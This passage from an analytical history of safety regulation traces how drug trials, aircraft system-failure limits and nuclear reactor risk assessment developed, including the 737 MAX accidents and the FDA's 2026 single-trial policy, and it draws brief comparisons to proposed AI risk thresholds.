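Like the letters that companies once sent the FDA, these reports don't show how many patients would have fallen ill without the drug. They work best for unusual injuries, such as the limb defects that thalidomide caused, and much less well when a drug causes more heart attacks in people who are already likely to have one. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a controlled trial showed that it increased heart attacks and strokes. Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA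 more power to order studies of drugs it had already approved.

### Common rules for trials

By the 1980s many governments required trials, but they differed on how companies should run and report them, so a company might have to repeat work to enter another market. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation to align these requirements. Drug companies had much the same reason to support it as the boiler makers who had faced different rules in each state.

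The council's good clinical practice guideline followed in 1996. It requires researchers to write down their plan before the trial begins, get approval from an independent ethics committee and obtain each participant's consent. The company paying for the trial must monitor the hospitals taking part, and investigators must keep records that inspectors can check against the reported results. Regulators could then rely more readily on trials from one another's countries. The council took six years to produce the guideline, but it could draw on decades of national experience.

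Drug regulators agreed on how to run a trial, which is easier than agreeing on how much evidence is enough. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, reported in 2026 that authorities outside the United States often demanded different evidence than the FDA did for the same cancer drugs.

### Dating the four milestones

People have sold remedies since antiquity, so the first commercial use of medicines is not a useful starting date. The 1906 act is a reasonable substitute, because by then manufacturers were selling branded drugs across the country and doctors were publicly warning about them. Safety and effectiveness need separate dates.

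| Milestone | Safety | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming the hazard | By 1906 | By 1906 |
| 2. Sharing scope and method | Mid-1960s, when companies ran a fairly standard set of animal tests | 1969, when the FDA defined an adequate controlled study |
| 3. Setting an acceptance criterion | 1938 | 1962 |
| 4. Making the practice required | 1938 | 1962 for new drugs, about 1984 for most older ones |

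Counting from 1906, it took the United States 32 years to require proof that medicines were safe, 56 to require proof that they were effective, and 63 to define what counted as proof of effectiveness. Other countries often acted later. West Germany, where thalidomide originated, did not require proof of effectiveness until 1978.

In both columns, Congress set the criterion before anyone had settled the method. Neither criterion is numerical. The FDA accepts worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill because the cancer drug's benefit is larger.

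Chemists could have tested the elixir on animals in 1906 as easily as in 1937, so ignorance explains little of the delay over safety. It explains more of the delay over effectiveness. Until 1948 few doctors had seen a modern randomised trial, and the AMA's drug council had no money to pay for clinical studies. The law came 14 years after the 1948 streptomycin trial, mainly because it was hard to get a bill through Congress.

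### Did the rules delay useful drugs?

Critics soon argued that the 1962 amendments cost more than they saved. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, concluded that the amendments had sharply reduced the number of new drugs. He compared the benefits patients lost with the money they no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, and estimated a net cost equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

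William Wardell and Lasagna, who had criticised drug testing in testimony to Kefauver's committee, compared Britain with the United States in *Regulation and Drug Development*. They found that American doctors waited longer for potentially valuable medicines, a gap that became known as the drug lag. Beta blockers, which slow the heart, are the best-known example. The FDA approved the first one in 1968, three years after European doctors could prescribe it. The agency did not approve one for preventing second heart attacks until 1981, although clinical evidence for that use had existed since 1974.

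Most researchers accept that there was a lag, but its cause is harder to establish. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before the amendments took effect, and it fell in other countries too, so at least part of the decline had some other cause. Congress's auditors traced much of the delay to working practices at the FDA and in the industry, which officials could improve without changing the law. An older article in the Cato Institute's archive disputes this and blames a deeper "malaise" in drug regulation.

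Peltzman's calculation also depends on what counts as a benefit of the law. If it counts only the money buyers save when an ineffective drug is removed, it leaves out the harm to patients such as the diabetics who took Banbar instead of insulin. Estimates of lives lost to delay can err in the other direction, by leaving out harms that nobody has found yet. In 1978 Wardell estimated that practolol, a beta blocker, could save 10,000 American lives a year. By then its maker had withdrawn it from general use. British doctors had prescribed it for several years before they discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Practolol was therefore a poor example, but other beta blockers saved lives without those effects, so the delay still did harm.

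The FDA later became faster while still requiring proof of effectiveness. From 1987, under pressure from people with AIDS, it let some seriously ill patients take experimental drugs outside trials. In 1992 it began approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, and usually required more study afterwards. The same year Congress allowed the agency to charge companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. The FDA now aims to review most new drugs in about ten months and the most promising in six. The faster reviews suggest that slow administration caused a good part of the lag. But companies still have to spend years on trials, and much of the harm from waiting still falls on patients with fatal diseases.

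### How many trials are enough?

The FDA's expectation of two successful trials grew out of the 1969 rules. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial with supporting evidence (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*). In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. That evidence could come from laboratory work on how the drug acts or from trials of similar drugs.

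Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one trial by luck, or 250 in 10,000. If it must pass two independent trials, the chance is 2.5 per cent of 2.5 per cent, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but argue that companies now know much more about a drug before they test it, so fewer useless drugs reach the final stage.

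The value of requiring a second trial depends on the share of tested drugs that work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. With one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the successes are false. With two trials, 81 working drugs pass, along with probably no more than one useless drug. If 500 of the 1,000 work, 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones pass a single trial, so fewer than 3 per cent of the successes are false. Requiring a second trial would then reject another 45 drugs that work. The case for one trial is therefore strongest where scientists understand the disease well enough to choose drugs that are likely to work. These figures assume that the trials have no flaws, but two trials with the same faulty design can both be wrong.

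The announcement changed practice less than its title suggests. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a similar point from Robert Califf, a former commissioner, though he thought a short article left too much unexplained. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whether Makary and Prasad had consulted anyone. Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer work for many years, said the change and the way officials announced it had contributed to his decision to leave.

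The same two officials had already proposed an exception for very rare diseases in November 2025. Under their "plausible mechanism" pathway, developers of treatments tailored to a few patients could rely more on evidence that the treatment corrects a known biological cause. Critics complained that the proposal lacked detail, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. The agency issued draft guidance on the pathway in February 2026.

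In June the FDA followed the one-trial announcement with a fuller draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A company relying on one trial will generally need either a highly persuasive result or strong confirmatory evidence, and reviewers may still recommend a second trial. The previous draft, from 2019, described two trials as more convincing than one. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the new version drops that comparison, though it largely describes what the FDA was already doing. By late July both Makary and Prasad had left the posts they held when they announced the policy. The FDA, which had first asked for two trials 57 years earlier, was still taking comments on the draft until 22 September.

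## Civil aviation, 1926 to the present

American aviation companies asked for regulation, which steamboat owners and sellers of patent medicines had mostly resisted. The first scheduled passenger airline began flying across Tampa Bay, Florida, in 1914. By the mid-1920s the industry's leaders believed that too few people would fly until the federal government made flying safer. In May 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which required federal licences for pilots and aircraft carrying passengers between states. It also required the Department of Commerce to investigate crashes and publish the causes. The department approved its first aircraft design, the Buhl Airster, a small biplane, in March 1927.

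Aircraft cross borders, so governments also needed common rules. In December 1944, 52 of them signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago. It came into force in 1947 and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes standards on subjects such as pilot licences and airworthiness. A government that departs from a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ, but ICAO has little power to punish a government that ignores a standard.

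The United States later supplied some of that power. In 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether other countries' aviation authorities met ICAO's standards, and in 1994 it decided to publish the results, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). Airlines from a country that fails the check cannot start new services to the United States. Many governments therefore did not face effective pressure to follow the rules until almost half a century after agreeing to them.

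### From single faults to combinations

Early airworthiness rules mostly prescribed features of the design, such as how much load a wing had to bear. For systems such as brakes and electrical power, American officials used a "single fault" test, under which an aircraft had to survive the failure of any one part. Engineers assumed that the part would fail and did not have to estimate how likely that was. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), a circular advising manufacturers on how to comply, calls "single fault" a misnomer, because engineers also had to consider hidden faults and any further faults that the first one caused.

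This worked less well as designers gave automatic systems jobs that a crew could not easily take over. An aircraft might survive losing either of two systems but not both, and engineers could no longer always judge the effects of such combinations from experience. In 1970 the FAA began requiring manufacturers to analyse multiple failures as well as single ones. Any failure that would prevent a safe landing had to be "extremely improbable", a phrase the agency did not define numerically until 1982.

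### One in a billion

British officials had needed a numerical safety target earlier, in the 1960s, when engineers in Britain were developing equipment to land airliners in fog too thick for the pilot to see well enough to take over. The Air Registration Board, which then oversaw British airworthiness, set a target of no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. A Trident airliner made the first automatic landing on a passenger flight in June 1965.

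Officials applied similar reasoning to the supersonic airliner Concorde. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current circular, traces today's figure to that work, though it credits the British Civil Aviation Authority, which did not exist until 1972. The calculation has three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all system failures together was 10⁻⁷ per hour.
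3. If an aircraft has about 100 different failure conditions that could destroy it, and each gets an equal share of the limit, each may occur no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or once in a billion hours.

The Concorde standard stopped at the second step. To check a design against the overall limit, engineers had to analyse every system and add up the results, which proved onerous. British officials therefore divided the limit into equal shares when they carried the Concorde rules over into their general requirements. The accident rate in the first step came from experience, but the authorities assumed the figure of 100 failure conditions "arbitrarily", according to *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators.

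A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A failure condition that occurs at exactly the permitted rate would have about a 9 per cent chance of happening at least once in that time. That fits the FAA's verbal definition of an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to happen to any aircraft of that type. But if the aircraft had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet could expect nine disasters. The limit therefore protects well against any one failure but less well against all of them together, unless most systems are safer than the rules require.

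Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

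The FAA adopted the one-in-a-billion figure in its circular of September 1982. In June 1988 it replaced that circular with one that closely matched the European guidance. The main remaining difference was the Europeans' separate "hazardous" class, which the FAA did not formally add until 2024. Regulators still apply the figure to new kinds of aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to use it for electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities.

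No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, any one of which is enough to control it, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a billion. But if one failure in 100 also destroys the other two systems, the chance is at least 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the limit.

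In July 1989 the rear engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and fragments disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. The designers had thought this so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. The pilots steered with the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing.

The FAA requires more than a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, with narrow exceptions for physically implausible failures. A design can also fail the test despite meeting the rate if experience indicates that the failure does occur. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) correctly cites the aviation figure as an example of a limit on acceptable risk, but regulators use it alongside the older single-failure rule, which involves no probabilities.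 They don't apply the figure to software because, as the JAA guidance explains, nobody can tell how many errors remain in a finished program. Developers instead follow a standard for writing, checking and documenting code.

### The 22-year wait for a new rule

By the 1990s American and European rules on system failures were similar but not identical, so a manufacturer selling in both markets had to satisfy both. In 1991 the FAA set up an advisory committee, with members from across the industry, partly to produce better regulations in less time. The FAA asked the committee to align the two sets of rules in *System Design and Analysis Harmonization and Technology Update* (1996). The committee sent its recommendation on 13 August 2002. EASA adopted its version in October 2003, and the FAA published its final rule on 27 August 2024, 22 years after the recommendation.

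Part of the delay came from a technical disagreement among several working groups, which had proposed conflicting ways to deal with hidden failures. In 2006 the FAA asked a new group to reconcile the proposals, and it reported in May 2010. The disagreement doesn't explain why the agency then took another twelve years to formally propose a rule. Europe was slow too. EASA's *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments* dates its proposal on the subject to January 2014, and the agency adopted the new criteria in January 2020.

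A hidden failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as the breakdown of a backup pump. Suppose the backup is broken a tenth of the time and the main pump fails once in 100 million hours. The chance of losing both is 10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁸, or one in a billion, per hour, so the design appears to pass even though the aircraft has no backup on a tenth of its flights. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the old regulations could let such designs through.

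Under the new rule, manufacturers must eliminate significant hidden failures where practical. Where a hidden failure and one more failure could together destroy the aircraft, the chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than one in 1,000. If it is present, the chance of the other failure must be no more than about one in 100,000 per hour. The overall limit of one in a billion still applies. Airlines must also carry out the inspections that the manufacturer's analysis relies on.

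The rule also addresses recommendations made in 1999 by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents. The board had concluded that jammed rudder valves probably caused two Boeing 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994, which killed 157 people. It wanted future airliners to be controllable after such a jam. The FAA ordered a new rudder system for existing 737s in 2002, but took another 22 years to change the general regulation.

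The delay probably did less harm than its length suggests. Manufacturers that wanted to sell in Europe already had to meet the European rules, the industry already did many of the inspections, and the FAA could impose special conditions on individual designs. When the FAA finally proposed the rule, almost every organisation that commented asked it to follow the European text more closely. Like boiler makers and drug companies, aircraft manufacturers wanted a single set of requirements.

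### Learning from crashes and near misses

Aviation authorities also learned much from studying failures. ICAO adopted its accident investigation standards in 1951. Under these standards, investigators look for causes to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. From 1958, American airliners that flew above 25,000 feet had to carry a flight data recorder, which gave investigators evidence even when nobody survived.

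Airlines can learn the same lessons from near misses as from crashes, without the deaths, but only if crews report them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

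The FAA started a national reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in April 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. This change came 16 months after the crash and required no new science.

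Airlines run similar systems of their own. Carl Macrae's study *Close Calls*, reviewed in Downer (2017, *Book Review*), examines how airlines draw safety lessons from near misses. Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years.

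Many accidents had more to do with how crews worked together than with machines. In March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, the most in any aviation accident. The KLM captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, began his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway, but did not press the point when the captain said it had.

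NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, after a United crew ran out of fuel over Portland, Oregon, while the captain concentrated on a landing-gear fault. In 1981 United began training captains to invite challenges and junior crew members to make them. The captain of the DC-10 that reached Sioux City credited this training for the way his crew worked. The FAA made the training compulsory for airline pilots from 1998, 21 years after Tenerife. Fatal accidents are too rare for anyone to measure how many the training has prevented.

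In 2013 ICAO adopted an annex on safety management, its first new annex in more than 30 years. It requires governments to make airlines and other aviation organisations look for hazards continually, assess the risks, and check whether their precautions work. The FAA required this of American airlines in 2015. Much of the thinking was already familiar. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of airlines, manufacturers and officials, had been using accident data to choose precautions since the late 1990s.

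Over the same period, flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague estimated the worldwide risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight would die in an accident or attack:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
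| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved each decade at first and then fell faster. These figures cannot separate the effect of shared safety practices from that of better engines, navigation and weather forecasts, but they show that the risk kept falling long after governments had agreed on the basic rules.

### How long agreement took

Aviation reached the milestones at different times for the basic licensing of aircraft and crews and for the analysis of complex systems.

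| Milestone | Basic licensing and airworthiness | Failures of complex systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming the hazard | By 1926 | 1960s |
| 2. Sharing scope and method | From 1947, through ICAO | 1982 in the United States, 1988 for a closely matched transatlantic method |
| 3. Setting an acceptance criterion | No overall numerical limit | 1960s in Britain, 1970 in words and 1982 in numbers in the United States |
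| 4. Making the practice required | 1926 in the United States | 1970 in the United States |

Licensing came 12 years after the first scheduled passenger service, international rules took effect after 33 years, and the FAA published a numerical limit after 68. The last figure exaggerates the delay, because airliners did not depend on complex automatic systems for most of that time. The FAA's limit came 17 years after the first automatic landing with passengers. British officials set their criteria while engineers were still designing Concorde, years before it carried paying passengers. Boiler and drug regulators, by contrast, usually acted only after many people had died.

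Airlines and manufacturers had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. One airline's crash made the news and frightened passengers away from every airline. Officials also controlled access to airports and could ground an aircraft, so a company that refused to follow the rules could not sell its product.

### Does calculation make airliners safe?

In *Rational Accidents*, John Downer, a researcher at the University of Bristol, argues that calculations cannot explain why airliners are so reliable. He reasons that to show a system will fail no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need tests and models that capture everything likely to go wrong in that time. For a limit of once in 100,000 hours, they must also capture events ten times as rare. For a limit of once in a billion hours, obscure combinations of weather, wear and software could matter, and no test reproduces the world closely enough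 to reveal them all. The calculation may be correct and still rest on a mistaken belief that nobody had reason to doubt. Downer calls crashes caused by such beliefs "rational accidents".

The makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, tested a section of its cabin for metal fatigue by pressurising it repeatedly, and the section survived about 18,000 cycles. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. The test section had lasted longer because the engineers had earlier put it under very high pressure to check its strength, which made its metal more resistant to fatigue than that of the aircraft in service. Investigators found the problem by pressurising a whole Comet in a water tank until it burst.

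Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes the extreme reliability of airliners to decades of learning from crashes and near misses. Manufacturers could apply those lessons to new models because they changed their basic designs slowly, often delaying or giving up attractive new materials and technologies. Regulators cannot fully enforce such caution. They can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, for instance, but somebody still has to judge which changes are light. In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), Downer had raised related doubts about the role of backup systems.

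If this is right, an industry with little service history cannot get the same assurance by copying aviation's calculations. Levy and Perl (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Bounding the Black Box*. They propose certifying AI systems against a stated probability of failure, and cite the one-in-a-billion requirement as proof that this is possible for complex systems. Regulators, however, do not use that figure to measure software errors. Levy and Perl also write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's standard, but a good safety record does not show that the calculations produced it.

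A better reply is that Downer and the regulators disagree less than they appear to. The FAA requires engineers to assume that any single part will fail, to keep backup systems apart and to use judgement as well as numbers. These precautions help even when the calculated probability is wrong. Working through combinations of failures can also expose a weakness before anyone dies. The 777, Boeing's first airliner with electronic flight controls, entered service in 1995, and no passenger died in a crash of one until 2013. If reliability came only from experience with the same technology, such a large change should have caused more trouble.

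The 777 is consistent with Downer's argument, because Boeing kept the familiar layout of its earlier airliners and applied what it had learned from them. The FAA's defence of the one-in-a-billion figure also partly supports him. The agency has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, along with other precautions, have proved acceptably safe in service. Analysis probably removes many errors at the start, and experience removes many of those it misses. Nobody has separated the two effects well enough to say which matters more.

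### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted larger engines to a design that regulators first approved in 1967, and the new engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

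Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply to failures classed as "major", so the design could depend on one sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The company later made MCAS much more powerful without properly reassessing the danger.

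Other safeguards were weak too. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, and its own specialists did not fully understand the final version of MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without costly simulator training, and the pilot manuals did not explain MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix to MCAS. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after most other countries had done so.

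Downer attributes these accidents to avoidable shortcomings in the design, so they were not rational accidents in his sense. Engineers had known for decades that sensors fail and that critical systems need backups. The software did what Boeing had specified, so Levy and Perl's claim about certified software can be literally true and still offer little reassurance. The shared method failed because a mistaken assumption about pilots was introduced at the start, and the people checking it lacked the information and independence to correct it. The 737's long history did not protect passengers either, because Boeing had commercial reasons to present a significant change as a small one.

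The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. The following month Congress tightened the certification process. Partly in response, the FAA issued a circular in 2024 that asks manufacturers to document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. Downer found this more worrying than a failure with an obscure cause, because ordinary checks should catch missing bolts. FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), published that April, requires aircraft manufacturers to run the kind of safety-management system required of American airlines since 2015. Congress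 had ordered the change in 2020, after the MAX crashes.

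## Nuclear power, 1947 to 2026

Nuclear officials had to decide how safe a reactor should be before anyone had seen a serious reactor accident, whereas aviation officials could learn from crashes almost from the start. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside experts. Experts had therefore identified the industry's main hazard ten years before the first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957.

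### The isolation rule

The committee, under the physicist Edward Teller, worried most about the reactors at Hanford in Washington State, where General Electric (GE) made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Its members feared that one of them could run out of control and explode more violently than anyone had thought possible. They proposed to keep people at a distance that depended on the reactor's power:

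exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

Under the siting rule, nobody should live within a radius, in miles, of one hundredth of the square root of a reactor's power in kilowatts. One Hanford reactor ran at 250 megawatts, or 250,000 kilowatts, so nobody should have lived within 5 miles of it.

Even Hanford, which the government had chosen for its isolation, was too small for this rule. Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has a map in which the circles around the reactors cross the edge of the reservation. A large modern power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat and would need a radius of 17 miles, or more than 900 square miles, without residents. Electricity companies wanted to build much closer to their customers.

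The committee defended the rule by writing that "in our present state of knowledge" it could not recommend letting people live any nearer. But the government needed Hanford's plutonium and would not shut the reactors. The committee asked GE for "foolproof" safety devices, and GE never found any. Designers of later reactors relied less on distance and more on containment, a strong building around the reactor meant to hold whatever escapes from it.

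### Credible accidents

No designer could protect a reactor against everything, so the AEC required protection against accidents that it considered credible. It first called these "maximum credible accidents" and later "design-basis accidents". They included a loss of outside electricity and a major break in the pipes that carry cooling water. The AEC excluded meteor strikes, although they were possible. Designers had to show that the plant could withstand each of the included accidents, whatever its exact probability.

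In 1962 the AEC added a limit on the radiation dose to neighbours. A person who stood at the edge of the site for two hours after the worst listed accident could receive no more than 25 rem. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year.

Reviewers could apply this method without accident statistics, but they had to judge which accidents were credible. A plant might survive the largest pipe break and still fail after several small faults that nobody had listed. GE, which also had a commercial interest in looser containment rules, made this objection in the 1960s.

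### The search for a probability

Teller's committee had wanted probabilities as well as judgement. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, recounts that in 1950 the committee noted that other industries commonly estimated the probability of accidents. The committee said its worries would end if someone could show that a reactor disaster was a one-in-a-million event.

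In a 1953 memorandum, "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster", GE's head of statistics at Hanford proposed a way to estimate how likely a reactor disaster was. A disaster would come at the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, and engineers could calculate the chain's probability if they knew how often each link failed. Eight months later GE concluded that it could not get realistic answers. Its staff could not think of all the possible chains, and their failure records did not suit the method. Its statisticians also understood too little about reactors, and its engineers too little about statistics. GE went on collecting data on parts, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they still had no working model.

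In 1957, when Congress was deciding how to insure nuclear plants, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, but it could not calculate how likely that was. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and reported a chance of about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would suggest that one could be found.

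Opponents of nuclear power cited the estimated deaths, and supporters had no reliable figure for how likely an accident was. In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to improve the result. The result was worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had become larger. The AEC then tried to add probabilities. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of a reactor's operation. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgement, ranged from once in 100 million years to once in 10 quadrillion. AEC staff considered these figures useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

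### How probabilistic risk assessment works

In 1962 engineers at Bell Labs who were working on American ballistic missiles developed the fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and traces it back to its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the failure, analysts add the probabilities of the causes, which is accurate enough when those probabilities are small. If all the causes must occur together and are independent, analysts multiply the probabilities. An event tree works forward from an initial fault through each safety system that could stop it. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines fault trees and event trees.

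Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and either one can run the cooling pumps. If both fail, the crew has a 9 in 10 chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. The yearly chance of damage to the reactor core from this sequence is:

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000

That calculation treats the generators as independent. Suppose that one time in 500 both fail together, perhaps because the same mechanic serviced both incorrectly. This adds a second route to the same accident:

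1/20 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

The total is about 1 in 83,000, six times the first answer. Analysts then do the same for every other sequence they can think of and add up the results. To find the risk to the public, they also estimate how often the containment would fail and how many people the escaping radiation would harm. The answer will be too low if they have missed an important sequence or a shared cause of failure.

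Estimates could differ enormously for this reason. In the late 1960s experts debated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when something else went wrong. GE put it at less than one in 400 trillion, an estimate that Stephen Hanauer, a senior technical adviser at the AEC, called "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000, at least 40 billion times as high. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

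By then the AEC had to use probabilities. In 1966 experts reviewing plans for large reactors in Illinois and New York realised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Until then, officials had counted on the containment to hold in any accident. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that they now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely. AEC staff adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million years of a reactor's operation, though nobody could verify that a reactor met it. They allowed each cause a tenth of that risk, much as British aviation officials were dividing up their own limit.

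### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. The next year a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the new Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to justify leaving out the worst accidents. In March 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. Hanauer favoured the study but was uneasy about it, writing, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

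The sponsors wanted different things from the project. Several of the AEC's leaders hoped it would make people forget the 1957 study and reassure the public. Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the project from day to day, wanted a tool for regulators. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, did not want Rasmussen to estimate deaths until he had shown that accidents were improbable. Ramey gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious effects on health. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, so the estimate was mostly judgement.

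Nearly 60 people worked on the study, which took three years and cost about $3 million. They analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, to represent the two main American reactor types. They built fault trees for the safety systems, estimated how often pumps, valves and operators failed, and modelled how radioactive material would spread. The draft appeared in August 1974 and the final report in October 1975. Between those dates, the NRC took over regulation from the AEC, which Congress abolished because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

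The draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, almost 60 times the figure that officials had long assumed. A country with 100 such reactors could expect a core melt about every 170 years. But most core melts would do far less harm than the 1957 study had led people to fear. The largest pipe breaks, on which designers had concentrated, contributed less to the risk than small leaks, human error and faults that disabled several systems at once.

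Most readers encountered the study through its executive summary, which grew out of a section that Ramey had asked for. The summary compared the risk from reactors with the risk from aeroplane crashes, hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers and officials had long records of those disasters, but the figures for reactors were highly uncertain, and the summary played down that uncertainty. The AEC's chairman told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

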